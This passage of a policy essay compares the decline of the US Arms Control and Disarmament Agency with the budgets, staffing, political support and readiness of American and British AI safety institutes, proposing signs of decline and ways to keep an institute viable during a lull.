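| ACDA, 1995 | $61.2 million | $130 million |
| ACDA, 1997 | $41.5 million | $85 million |
| US institute, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| US institute under the House bill | $20 million a year | $20 million |
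| US institute under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | $100 million |
| UK institute, 2026–27 | £60 million | $80 million |

The right-hand column is roughly adjusted for US consumer price inflation. By this measure, the US institute's funding is less than a fifth of ACDA's just after Nixon's cuts. ACDA needed more because it also had to support negotiators abroad, but the gap is still very large. However, ACDA's larger budget was not enough to save it.

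ACDA's staff ranged from about 150 in its leanest years to about 250 when it closed. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26.

### What $10 million buys

Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, equipment and a share of the office. This is probably not far off, since ACDA's last budgets work out at roughly $340,000 per employee in today's money. An institute with $10 million could then employ 33 people with nothing left for computing, or 16 if it spent half its money on computing.

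| Yearly budget | Specialists with no computing | Specialists with half spent on computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33 | 16 |
| $20 million | 66 | 33 |
| $80 million | 266 | 133 |
| $100 million | 333 | 166 |

Sixteen people would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models, while also writing guidance and negotiating with developers. Two resignations from the same team could stop a line of testing. The American institute can borrow experts from other agencies through its testing taskforce, but those experts have other jobs.

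Cutting the computing budget to save jobs would make the results less reliable. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheaper tests could lead governments to underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, suppose an AI agent has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. A tester who can afford only one attempt will usually see it fail. The chance of at least one success rises to 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with fifty, which a real attacker might pay for.

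An underfunded institute may test a dangerous model with too little computing power and report that it is fairly safe, with no failure obvious to outsiders. It should publish how much computing power each test used, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a limited test.

### Four ways to provide the money

Most American agencies depend on annual appropriations, which Congress can raise quickly in a crisis but often finishes late. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and in November the government was still running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A stopgap usually keeps spending at the previous year's level, so an institute can't safely hire for an expansion that Congress has yet to fund. The foundation, which campaigns for research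 funding, also warned that the administration could delay or redirect money after Congress had approved it.

Britain sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, which makes it easier to offer someone a three-year job. The settlement of June 2025 covered most day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and capital spending, which includes research, until 2029–30. But a settlement made during a lull can last into the next crisis. DSIT's plans, published a month after Anthropic held back Mythos, cut the institute's research spending by £9 million, or 13 per cent, "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The department's total research spending rose by 3.5 per cent.

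The government reversed course in October. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it promised the institute an additional £120 million as a single total. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise the institute's yearly spending by two-thirds. The institute got its increase because concern had returned, so the episode is little evidence of how it would fare if concern stayed low for a long time.

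A protected budget line stops the parent department from spending an institute's money on something else. Holum thought a revived arms control agency would need one, so that the department providing its offices and services could not "starve it into submission". DSIT did not list the British institute's budget as protected for 2026–27, and ministers could move unspent money between programmes during the year. Even when a budget is protected, the Treasury can relax the protection and a legislature can cut the total.

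Control of the money also affects who really runs an institute. In 2005 Holum argued that White House "czars" rarely achieve much when departments control staff and funds. If the American institute's senior officials moved to the White House but its budget stayed at Commerce, they might have better access to the President but still be unable to hire anyone.

Finally, industry can help fund an institute. DSIT expected about £231 million in 2026–27 from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and about £121 million in fees from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Both regulators have legal powers over the organisations that pay them, but an AI institute that tests by consent lacks such powers, so a developer that disliked a report could withhold its fee and its next model. An institute would also have far fewer payers. Very many organisations handle personal data,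 but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and losing one could leave a gap in the institute's budget.

The safest arrangement is probably a multi-year grant in a protected budget line, large enough to cover permanent staff and a basic set of tests, with a reserve that leaders can release in an emergency. Congress could do something similar by letting the institute spend its appropriation over several years. A government that wants companies to contribute should impose a levy by law and collect it through the finance ministry, so that no company's payment depends on its test results. The grant should also rise with costs. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, the House bill's $20 million would buy only about $17 million worth of work by 2032.

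### How the State Department lost ACDA's experts

Experienced people were already leaving ACDA before the merger. The Stimson Center found in 1992 that the agency was having increasing trouble filling its top jobs, despite modest increases in funding. Specialists who want to influence policy have little reason to join an agency that others ignore.

After 1999 the experts faced a different problem, because they now worked in a department run by diplomats. *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* (Wulf, Rust and Ward, 2008) describes how their careers changed. At ACDA a civil servant could spend years on one subject and rise to run the office for it. The State Department reduced the number of senior executive posts for civil servants in the relevant bureaus and gave several office directorships to Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who move between postings.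 Physicists could see that the best jobs were going to other people, and they had better offers outside government.

Holum thought the department's managers believed that a skilled generalist could master any subject. In their view, scientists should draft talking points and answer questions while diplomats led the negotiations. He argued that an expert could learn to negotiate more easily than a diplomat on a three-year posting could learn the details of arms control. Diplomats who did learn them often saw their careers stall while colleagues in traditional diplomacy won promotion. By 2013, ACDA's technical knowledge was "rapidly disappearing" because staff had retired or left in frustration and recruitment was slow. Ratz, whose interviews Holum drew on, called this "crowding out".

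Five years after the merger, diplomats had not taken over at least one bureau. State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) found only two Foreign Service officers in the bureau's Washington posts and recommended a better balance. The crowding out was probably worse in other bureaus, or became worse after the 2005 reorganisation removed more senior posts. Most of the testimony also comes from ACDA's own veterans, and Holum had commented on drafts of the 2008 report. But their explanation is plausible because ordinary career incentives could have crowded out the experts without anyone plotting against them.

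### Choices about staff

An AI institute inside a large department could lose its experts in the same way. The British institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, where many officials build careers by moving between subjects. Its best testers need a way to reach senior grades without becoming general managers, and leading a testing team should require technical experience. Wulf and colleagues recommended a similar career path for arms control specialists. They also wanted the State Department to count an assignment in arms control or a similar field when it promoted diplomats. Reif (2008) went further in *Fact Sheet on Strengthening Arms Control and Nonproliferation* and suggested requiring diplomats to take arms control assignments. A requirement would fill posts, but some of the people in them would not want to be there.

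Pay is harder to fix. No government is likely to match what a leading AI company offers, and a large rise for a few specialists would annoy everyone else in the department. An institute can instead offer early access to models from several competing companies and a chance to work with classified information. It can also let researchers publish, which they need to do if they want to return to a university. The American institute's halt in publishing may therefore have made recruitment harder as well as leaving the public uninformed.

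Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, can bring in skills that an institute can't afford permanently. ACDA took military officers on secondment, and Wulf and colleagues thought the mixture had worked well. Staff can also be lent out. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) wanted the State Department to place American experts in bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI institute could lend testers to its foreign counterparts when work at home is slow, which would keep their skills fresh, though they might not come back. Secondees from AI companies raise a more serious problem because they have a conflict of interest, and they shouldn't test their employer's models or those of its rivals.

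Governments often hire too slowly to compete for technical staff. Wulf and colleagues suggested special authority to recruit specialists and bring back retired officials. The arms control bureau already had some staff hired through special routes, and inspectors listed this among the shortcomings in its hiring. Such routes are worth having, but the institute should use them only for people it can't recruit otherwise, and offer those who do well a way into permanent jobs.

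The House bill's cap on technical experts would matter more if Congress raised the American institute's budget, since the institute might then have money for more experts but no authority to hire them. It would probably turn to contractors, who take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. The budget already limits hiring, so a second limit seems unnecessary. If legislators want a check on the special hiring authority, they could ask for a yearly report on how the institute used it.

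### How ACDA lost Congress

Graham used to joke that, for its size, ACDA was the most controversial government agency in the history of the world. For many years members of Congress protected it as their own creation.

By 1993 their support had weakened. Graham recalled "widespread neutrality with pockets of strong support", which turned into open opposition after the Republicans won the 1994 elections. In December 1996 some of the agency's long-standing supporters in Congress told Holum that it could no longer remain independent. They had concluded that the agency would lose, though they hadn't necessarily changed their minds about arms control.

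Legislators' pride in having created an agency is a weak basis for support because legislators retire. Thirty-five years after ACDA's founding, few of its original sponsors were left, and it had not found enough new supporters to replace them. Its work benefited almost everyone a little, and hardly any voters or companies would have noticed its closure. By the end of 1996, even the departments that had helped save it in 1993 were no longer defending it.

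### Who would defend the AI institutes?

Legislators are the American institute's most visible defenders. Members of both parties have voted in committee to write it into law and pressed the administration to let it publish. It is unclear whether they would stay united in a real dispute. On the day of the committee vote, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centres if she offered an amendment to it.

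The institute needs more than one sponsor. It could brief new committee members every two years and tell them which results other agencies had used. Research grants would also help, because universities that receive them have a reason to complain about cuts. The British institute already funds outside research on a large scale. The American one can't fund much on $10 million, so its small budget limits its political support as well as its testing.

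Companies that want a single government tester are a second group of supporters, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American institute more money. This support will last only while the institute remains convenient for the companies. They have also promised to give private evaluators access, and might come to prefer those evaluators if the government's tests became slower or its reports more embarrassing.

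Security agencies have a more lasting interest, because they will still worry about foreign hackers and weapon-makers after the public has moved on. Several already take part in the American institute's testing taskforce. But an agency that values the tests may not care who runs them, and the National Security Agency already has its own AI centre and a leading role in the June 2026 testing order. An institute is safer if it does something its partners can't easily copy, such as publicly comparing models from many companies.

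### The international network

Allied governments can make an institute more awkward to close, even though they have no vote on its budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the UK government announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator.

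The network's members met companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that they compared testing tools, discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, and completed their first joint guidance on good practice. The United States was still a member, so the network had kept all its founders through the American lull and a change in its leadership.

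Membership in the network gives an institute useful but modest protection. A government that closed its institute would lose its say in setting common methods, and the institute's officials could point to that loss in a budget dispute, but a minister who wanted to save money would probably accept it. The network would offer more protection if its members divided the work, with each maintaining tests that the others relied on. Closing one institute would then damage several allies' testing, and their governments would have a reason to object beforehand.

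### Depending on the companies under test

Companies can support an institute with models, free computing, staff and political backing, but they can also withdraw any of these. DSIT reported that the British institute had access agreements with the major developers, but these remain voluntary. Even generous access may not be enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

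Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, is a warning of how much a public body could come to rely on AI developers. The government is investing £100 million in it, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it has no obvious duty to criticise its donors, but a testing institute does. A developer that supplied the computing for tests of its own model could limit the number of attempts, which would make the model look safer.

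An institute should pay for its most important tests from public money and publish the value of anything it accepts from a developer. It should also reserve enough money to buy ordinary access to a company's public models if that company withdraws its help.

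## Recognising decline and keeping revival possible

Even a well-funded institute can decline without its supporters noticing, because most of its losses have ordinary explanations. A director may resign for personal reasons, or another department may take over a task it can do faster. Supporters are more likely to spot a pattern if they score the same few signs of decline on the same date every year.

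### Six signs and how to score them

| Sign | Score "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Vacant senior posts | The top post has had no permanent holder for 90 days, or at least a third of the posts directly below it have none |
| Exclusion from key meetings | In the past year, senior officials settled a major question in the body's field, or sent a delegation to discuss one, without anyone from the body; or the body lost its own seat |
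| Lower real budget | The latest annual budget, after inflation, is at least 10 per cent below its highest level in the previous three years |
| Departures of specialists | In the past year, a fifth of all staff left, or half of any specialist team of five or more |
| Publications stopped | A kind of report that the body used to issue has not appeared for a year, or a superior has ordered it to stop |
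| Duties moved elsewhere | In the past year, the government gave another body the lead on work that this one had led or was already doing |

A "no" requires evidence that the sign is absent, and anything else counts as "unknown". The thresholds are judgement calls, but fixing them in advance makes it harder for scorers to find the answer they expect. In the 2005 column, the three State Department bureaus that inherited ACDA's work count as one body. The column covers their whole reorganisation, which ended in March 2006.

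| Sign | ACDA, May 1973 | ACDA, Dec 1996 | Successor bureaus, 2005 | US institute, June 2025 | US institute, Dec 2026 | UK institute, Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant senior posts | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Exclusion from key meetings | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lower real budget | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Departures of specialists | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
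| Publications stopped | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes | No |
| Duties moved elsewhere | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

ACDA showed every one of these signs in May 1973. *Director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a list of the agency's heads, shows the post vacant from 4 January to 10 July that year. The White House had shut Gerard Smith out of the final SALT I negotiations in May 1972, as *Arms Control Agency* reported, and had since put someone else in charge of the next round. Besides the budget cut, the agency lost a fifth of its employees after the 1972 election, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). Its yearly comparison of military spending had also stopped. Duncan Clarke, a political scientist, wrote in the Foreign Service Journal (1975) that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had reportedly feared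 the comparison would endanger his budget in Congress.

ACDA recovered from its decline in 1973. When the White House told Holum in December 1996 that the agency's independence had to end, only the budget clearly met a warning sign of decline. ACDA had led the American work on the test ban that year, so its main duties had not moved elsewhere. All four assistant directors had left "by early 1997", but that date is too vague to establish whether they had gone by December. The warning signs measure how well a body can do its work, and they miss political threats such as Helms's hold over the chemical weapons treaty.

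The evidence on the successor bureaus comes mainly from GAO's *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped* (2009). None of the three had an assistant secretary when the reorganisation took place. The office that dealt with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost nine of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation. The "no" for duties is misleading because the State Department abolished the only bureau devoted to arms control and divided its work between the others.

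The American institute showed more clear signs of decline in December 2026 than in June 2025, even though concern about AI had risen sharply. In June 2025 the only clear sign was its absence from the American delegation to the Paris summit. By late 2026 it had an acting head, it had been ordered to stop publishing evaluations, and larger agencies were in charge of designing the new tests. Concern about AI had brought the institute work, but it had also attracted stronger rivals and given officials a reason for secrecy.

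The British institute scores "yes" only for the 13 per cent cut in its research budget for 2026–27, which the Treasury has since promised to reverse. Half the scores for the AI institutes are unknown. For example, ABC News mentioned departures from the American institute but didn't give a number. Each institute could settle most of these questions by publishing a yearly count of its vacancies and departures in each specialism.

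### When the signs conflict

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a body can gain tasks and lose independence at the same time. The American institute gained work during 2026, but Reuters relayed a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, which could lead it to lose control over its findings. A scorer should therefore record separately what work the institute has and who can block or change its findings.

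Staff numbers can also mislead, because the number of positions can stay almost the same while senior staff leave and vacancies rise. GAO counted 440 positions in the arms control bureaus in 2004 and 434 in 2008, and the number of higher-ranking staff rose from 91 to 100. But by October 2008 only five of the 24 office directors and special representatives from the two merged bureaus still worked in that part of the department, and the share of civil service posts that were vacant had risen from 10 to 17 per cent.

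Results can also look good for years after an institution has started to weaken. The Stimson Center described ACDA's decline in 1992, shortly before the agency's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention produced a signed treaty. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a success often reflects the work of earlier staff and leaders. AI tests take weeks, so this delay should be shorter for AI safety institutes.

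None of the six signs would reveal that a director opposes the agency's mission. In 1986 Gerard Smith told the Christian Science Monitor that ACDA's influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative". ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, replied that the administration was challenging conventional wisdom and had got the Soviet Union to discuss real reductions. Two people who disagreed about arms control would have rated ACDA's leadership differently, so leadership doesn't belong on a list of signs that both are meant to assess the same way.

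### Why the agency recovered in the 1970s

Fred Iklé took over a badly damaged agency in July 1973. He was a political scientist from the Rand Corporation, and Senator Jackson, ACDA's leading critic, had warmly endorsed him. Krepon calls him "a reliable skeptic" about arms control. Within months he complained to a government commission that his role as the President's principal adviser had become "diluted to a significant extent".

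He still had a good deal to work with. According to Clarke's article in the Foreign Service Journal, ACDA had the largest group of systems analysts in national security outside the Pentagon. Henry Kissinger, who became Secretary of State that September, used them to check the Pentagon's studies. The agency also kept its seat on the panel that prepared American positions for the strategic arms talks, and it resumed its reports on military spending once Gerald Ford became President.

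Congress also did much to revive ACDA. It normally authorised the agency's funding for two years at a time, but for fiscal 1975 it authorised only one year so that it could carry out a full review. The resulting bill made the Director an adviser to the National Security Council and authorised $23.4 million over two years, slightly more than the administration had requested. It also required that Congress receive "impact statements" on how major new weapons would affect arms control.

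The Defense Department and the National Security Council's staff wanted President Ford to veto the bill, because they thought opponents of new weapons would use the statements against them. Cannon (1975), in *Enrolled Bill S. 1517*, relayed a warning from opponents of a veto that Congress would probably override it. The House had approved a similar requirement by 382 votes to 28, and Ford signed the bill.

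Graham concludes that a sidelined agency can come back if its structure is "solidly in place". That seems right, though the structure mattered partly because it gave Congress something to review, fund and strengthen. After 1999, members who cared about arms control had to pick out that work within a much larger department.

Iklé restored ACDA's ability to do its work more than its power to lead. Clarke found that the agency had no say in the decisions to deploy the Trident submarine or the B-1 bomber. GAO's *Statements that Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977) concluded that the impact statements had not achieved their aims, one of which was to give ACDA a bigger role. According to Krepon, a split within the agency between enthusiasts and opponents of strategic arms control also began with the analysts who arrived in this period.

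### What the government could not rebuild

According to a briefing reproduced by the Acronym Institute, ACDA would bring a "remarkable core of talent" when it joined the State Department in 1999, including legal skills and extensive knowledge of past treaties. Fourteen years later, Holum considered re-establishing the agency as it had been, but thought that its small, efficient administration and its general counsel's office were probably beyond recovery. The office had kept an exhaustive record of arms control negotiations and understood the terms of each agreement better than anyone else.

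Holum was arguing for a new agency, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to build one. The government still has many of ACDA's papers, but it probably lost the lawyers who could say which draft had settled which point and where to find it. New lawyers could read the files, but they would need years to learn what their predecessors knew.

### Proposals to bring the agency back

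Holum described three ways to rebuild. The simplest was to enforce the 1999 merger plan, much of which was still law, but he thought the State Department had already had "a fair test" and failed it. The government could instead recreate ACDA in full, despite the losses. He thought the most plausible course was an independent agency with shared administrative services, perhaps run by a senior presidential assistant ranked similarly to the White House budget director.

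In *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, Goodby and Koplow (2021) proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency with a wider remit, including cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons. It might take over some work from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and from the Pentagon office that inspects Russian sites. They argued that the new agency would put one full-time leader in charge of these dangers, offer specialists a career, and show that the country took the dangers seriously. They compared their case to the argument for the US Space Force.

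Cost is a weak objection to reviving the agency. Paul Bracken of Yale University calculated in The Hill (*Bring back the Arms Control Agency*) that the government could pay for it by buying 599 new nuclear missiles instead of 600.

Yet no president has adopted any of these plans. One obstacle is the need for a new law, which Reif expected to take several years. Timing makes this harder, since a president is best placed to create an agency in the first few months, when there is least time to do it. Wulf and colleagues advised the next president to decide on the structure before taking office in 2009, because urgent crises and disputes between departments would soon get in the way. Goodby and Koplow worried that an administration facing several treaty deadlines at once might not have time for a controversial bill, so they suggested that Biden could start with a special assistant in the White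 House and leave the agency until later.

Smaller reforms may also have weakened the case for a big one. In 2005 members of Congress introduced two bills to create a White House coordinator for stopping the spread of weapons, as Holum noted at the time. Obama later appointed one. The coordinator had no control over other departments' staff or budgets, but the appointment let the government say it had acted.

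The main reason is probably a lack of demand. Bracken writes that arms control has lost ground in Congress, in universities and with the public. The State Department's 2025 plan to merge its bureaus would have cut arms control staff further, continuing what the Arms Control Association describes as a trend since 1999. Supporters of a new agency need public concern about arms control, and the lack of it allowed the old agency to disappear.

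### Keeping an institute ready during a lull

Keeping part of an institute working costs much less than recreating it. Nobody has tried the measures below as a set. The cost estimates are rough and assume $300,000 a year for each specialist.

The most important thing to keep is a core team that continues to test new models. A team of twelve could have two specialists each in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, plus four people to maintain the software and manage the work. With $2 million for computing, it would cost about $5.6 million a year. The team should complete at least one full evaluation of a new model each year, because people who only maintain old tests will forget how to design new ones. However, a minister can cite the team as proof that the government has the risk covered. Good specialists may also avoid an office that seems to be doing little but waiting, and losing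 one would halve the team's expertise in a subject.

The institute also needs test records that a stranger could use, including the questions, scoring software, settings, raw answers and any faults that testers found later. It should keep copies of important open models too, so that future testers can run new tests on them. Two people could maintain the records for about $600,000 a year. Holum illustrates the value of such preparation with the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention already provided procedures and experts. But the most useful files would also be the most dangerous to lose, and ACDA's experience suggests that records are much less useful once the people who understand them have gone.

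Agreements with companies should stay in force until one side gives notice, perhaps six months ahead. The institute should use each agreement at least once a year, so that both sides know whom to call and how to transfer a model securely. This might take one negotiator and cost $300,000. The agreements would still be voluntary, and they could not cover companies that don't yet exist. A government can also interrupt them, as the US government did for 17 days in 2026.

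An institute can keep some of its expertise outside government. ACDA borrowed university scientists for renewable two-year terms, which Goodby and Koplow credit with strengthening its work in chemistry, biology and physics. An institute could pay for ten fellowships at universities and non-profits, at $200,000 each, on condition that the fellows keep their security clearances and return in an emergency. It could also keep a list of former staff on similar terms. However, interest in a subject can fade at universities too. Bracken's students at Yale had not heard of the Cold War debates over new weapons, because colleges rarely teach arms control now. Without the institute's money, the outside expertise might be lost during the same lull in interest that weakens the institute.

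Finally, the government could agree in advance on events that would make the institute grow, such as a model attacking a real organisation without instructions, or an open model passing a set score on a biology test. Either would release a reserve of, say, $10 million and permission to hire 20 people. The reserve would go unspent in most years, so any finance minister looking for savings would be tempted to cut it. Thresholds also go out of date, and a minister who doesn't want to spend the money can dispute whether an event counts. The government's auditor should decide whether it does, using evidence from the core team.

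These measures would cost about $8.5 million a year, excluding the reserve. The American institute's whole budget is $10 million, so Congress is already funding it at roughly the level of a body on standby, even though concern is high.

### Where the comparison breaks down

ACDA advised presidents and negotiated treaties, so it could achieve little without a president who would listen. A testing institute can influence customers and foreign governments through its published results, even if ministers ignore it. ACDA's lessons about rank, council seats and who leads negotiations therefore apply less strongly to a testing institute. For an AI institute, a halt in publishing is probably a worse sign than exclusion from a meeting.

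Expertise also goes out of date much faster in AI testing than in arms control. A lawyer who understood the 1972 missile treaty was still useful in 1999, whereas AI testers moved from public hacking challenges to real browser flaws and long simulated attacks in less than two years. Losing old records would therefore hurt an AI institute less than it hurt ACDA, and Holum's pessimism about rebuilding may not apply. But Iklé's example is less reassuring for an AI institute, because more than two years passed between his arrival at ACDA and the law that strengthened it. Open models now match the hacking skills of leading closed ones within months, so an institute that took as long to recover could miss several generations of models.

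Private companies can refuse to give an AI safety institute early access to their models, whereas a president could order other departments to give ACDA information. A statute and a supportive leader therefore help an institute less than ACDA's history suggests, unless the law also requires developers to hand over their models. Reviving an institute also takes more than money and staff, because companies that have stopped cooperating may be slow to start again.

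Another lesson from ACDA applies less to AI safety institutes because private evaluators exist. No private organisation could negotiate a treaty in ACDA's place when it lost its independence, but private evaluators can test AI models, and some developers have promised them access. Closing a government institute would therefore not end all outside testing, and a government could pay these groups to preserve skills during a lull. However, they generally lack access to secret weapons research, and they too need the developer's consent to test a model. A minister who wants to save money could also cite them as a reason to close the institute, which is a better argument than ACDA's opponents had.
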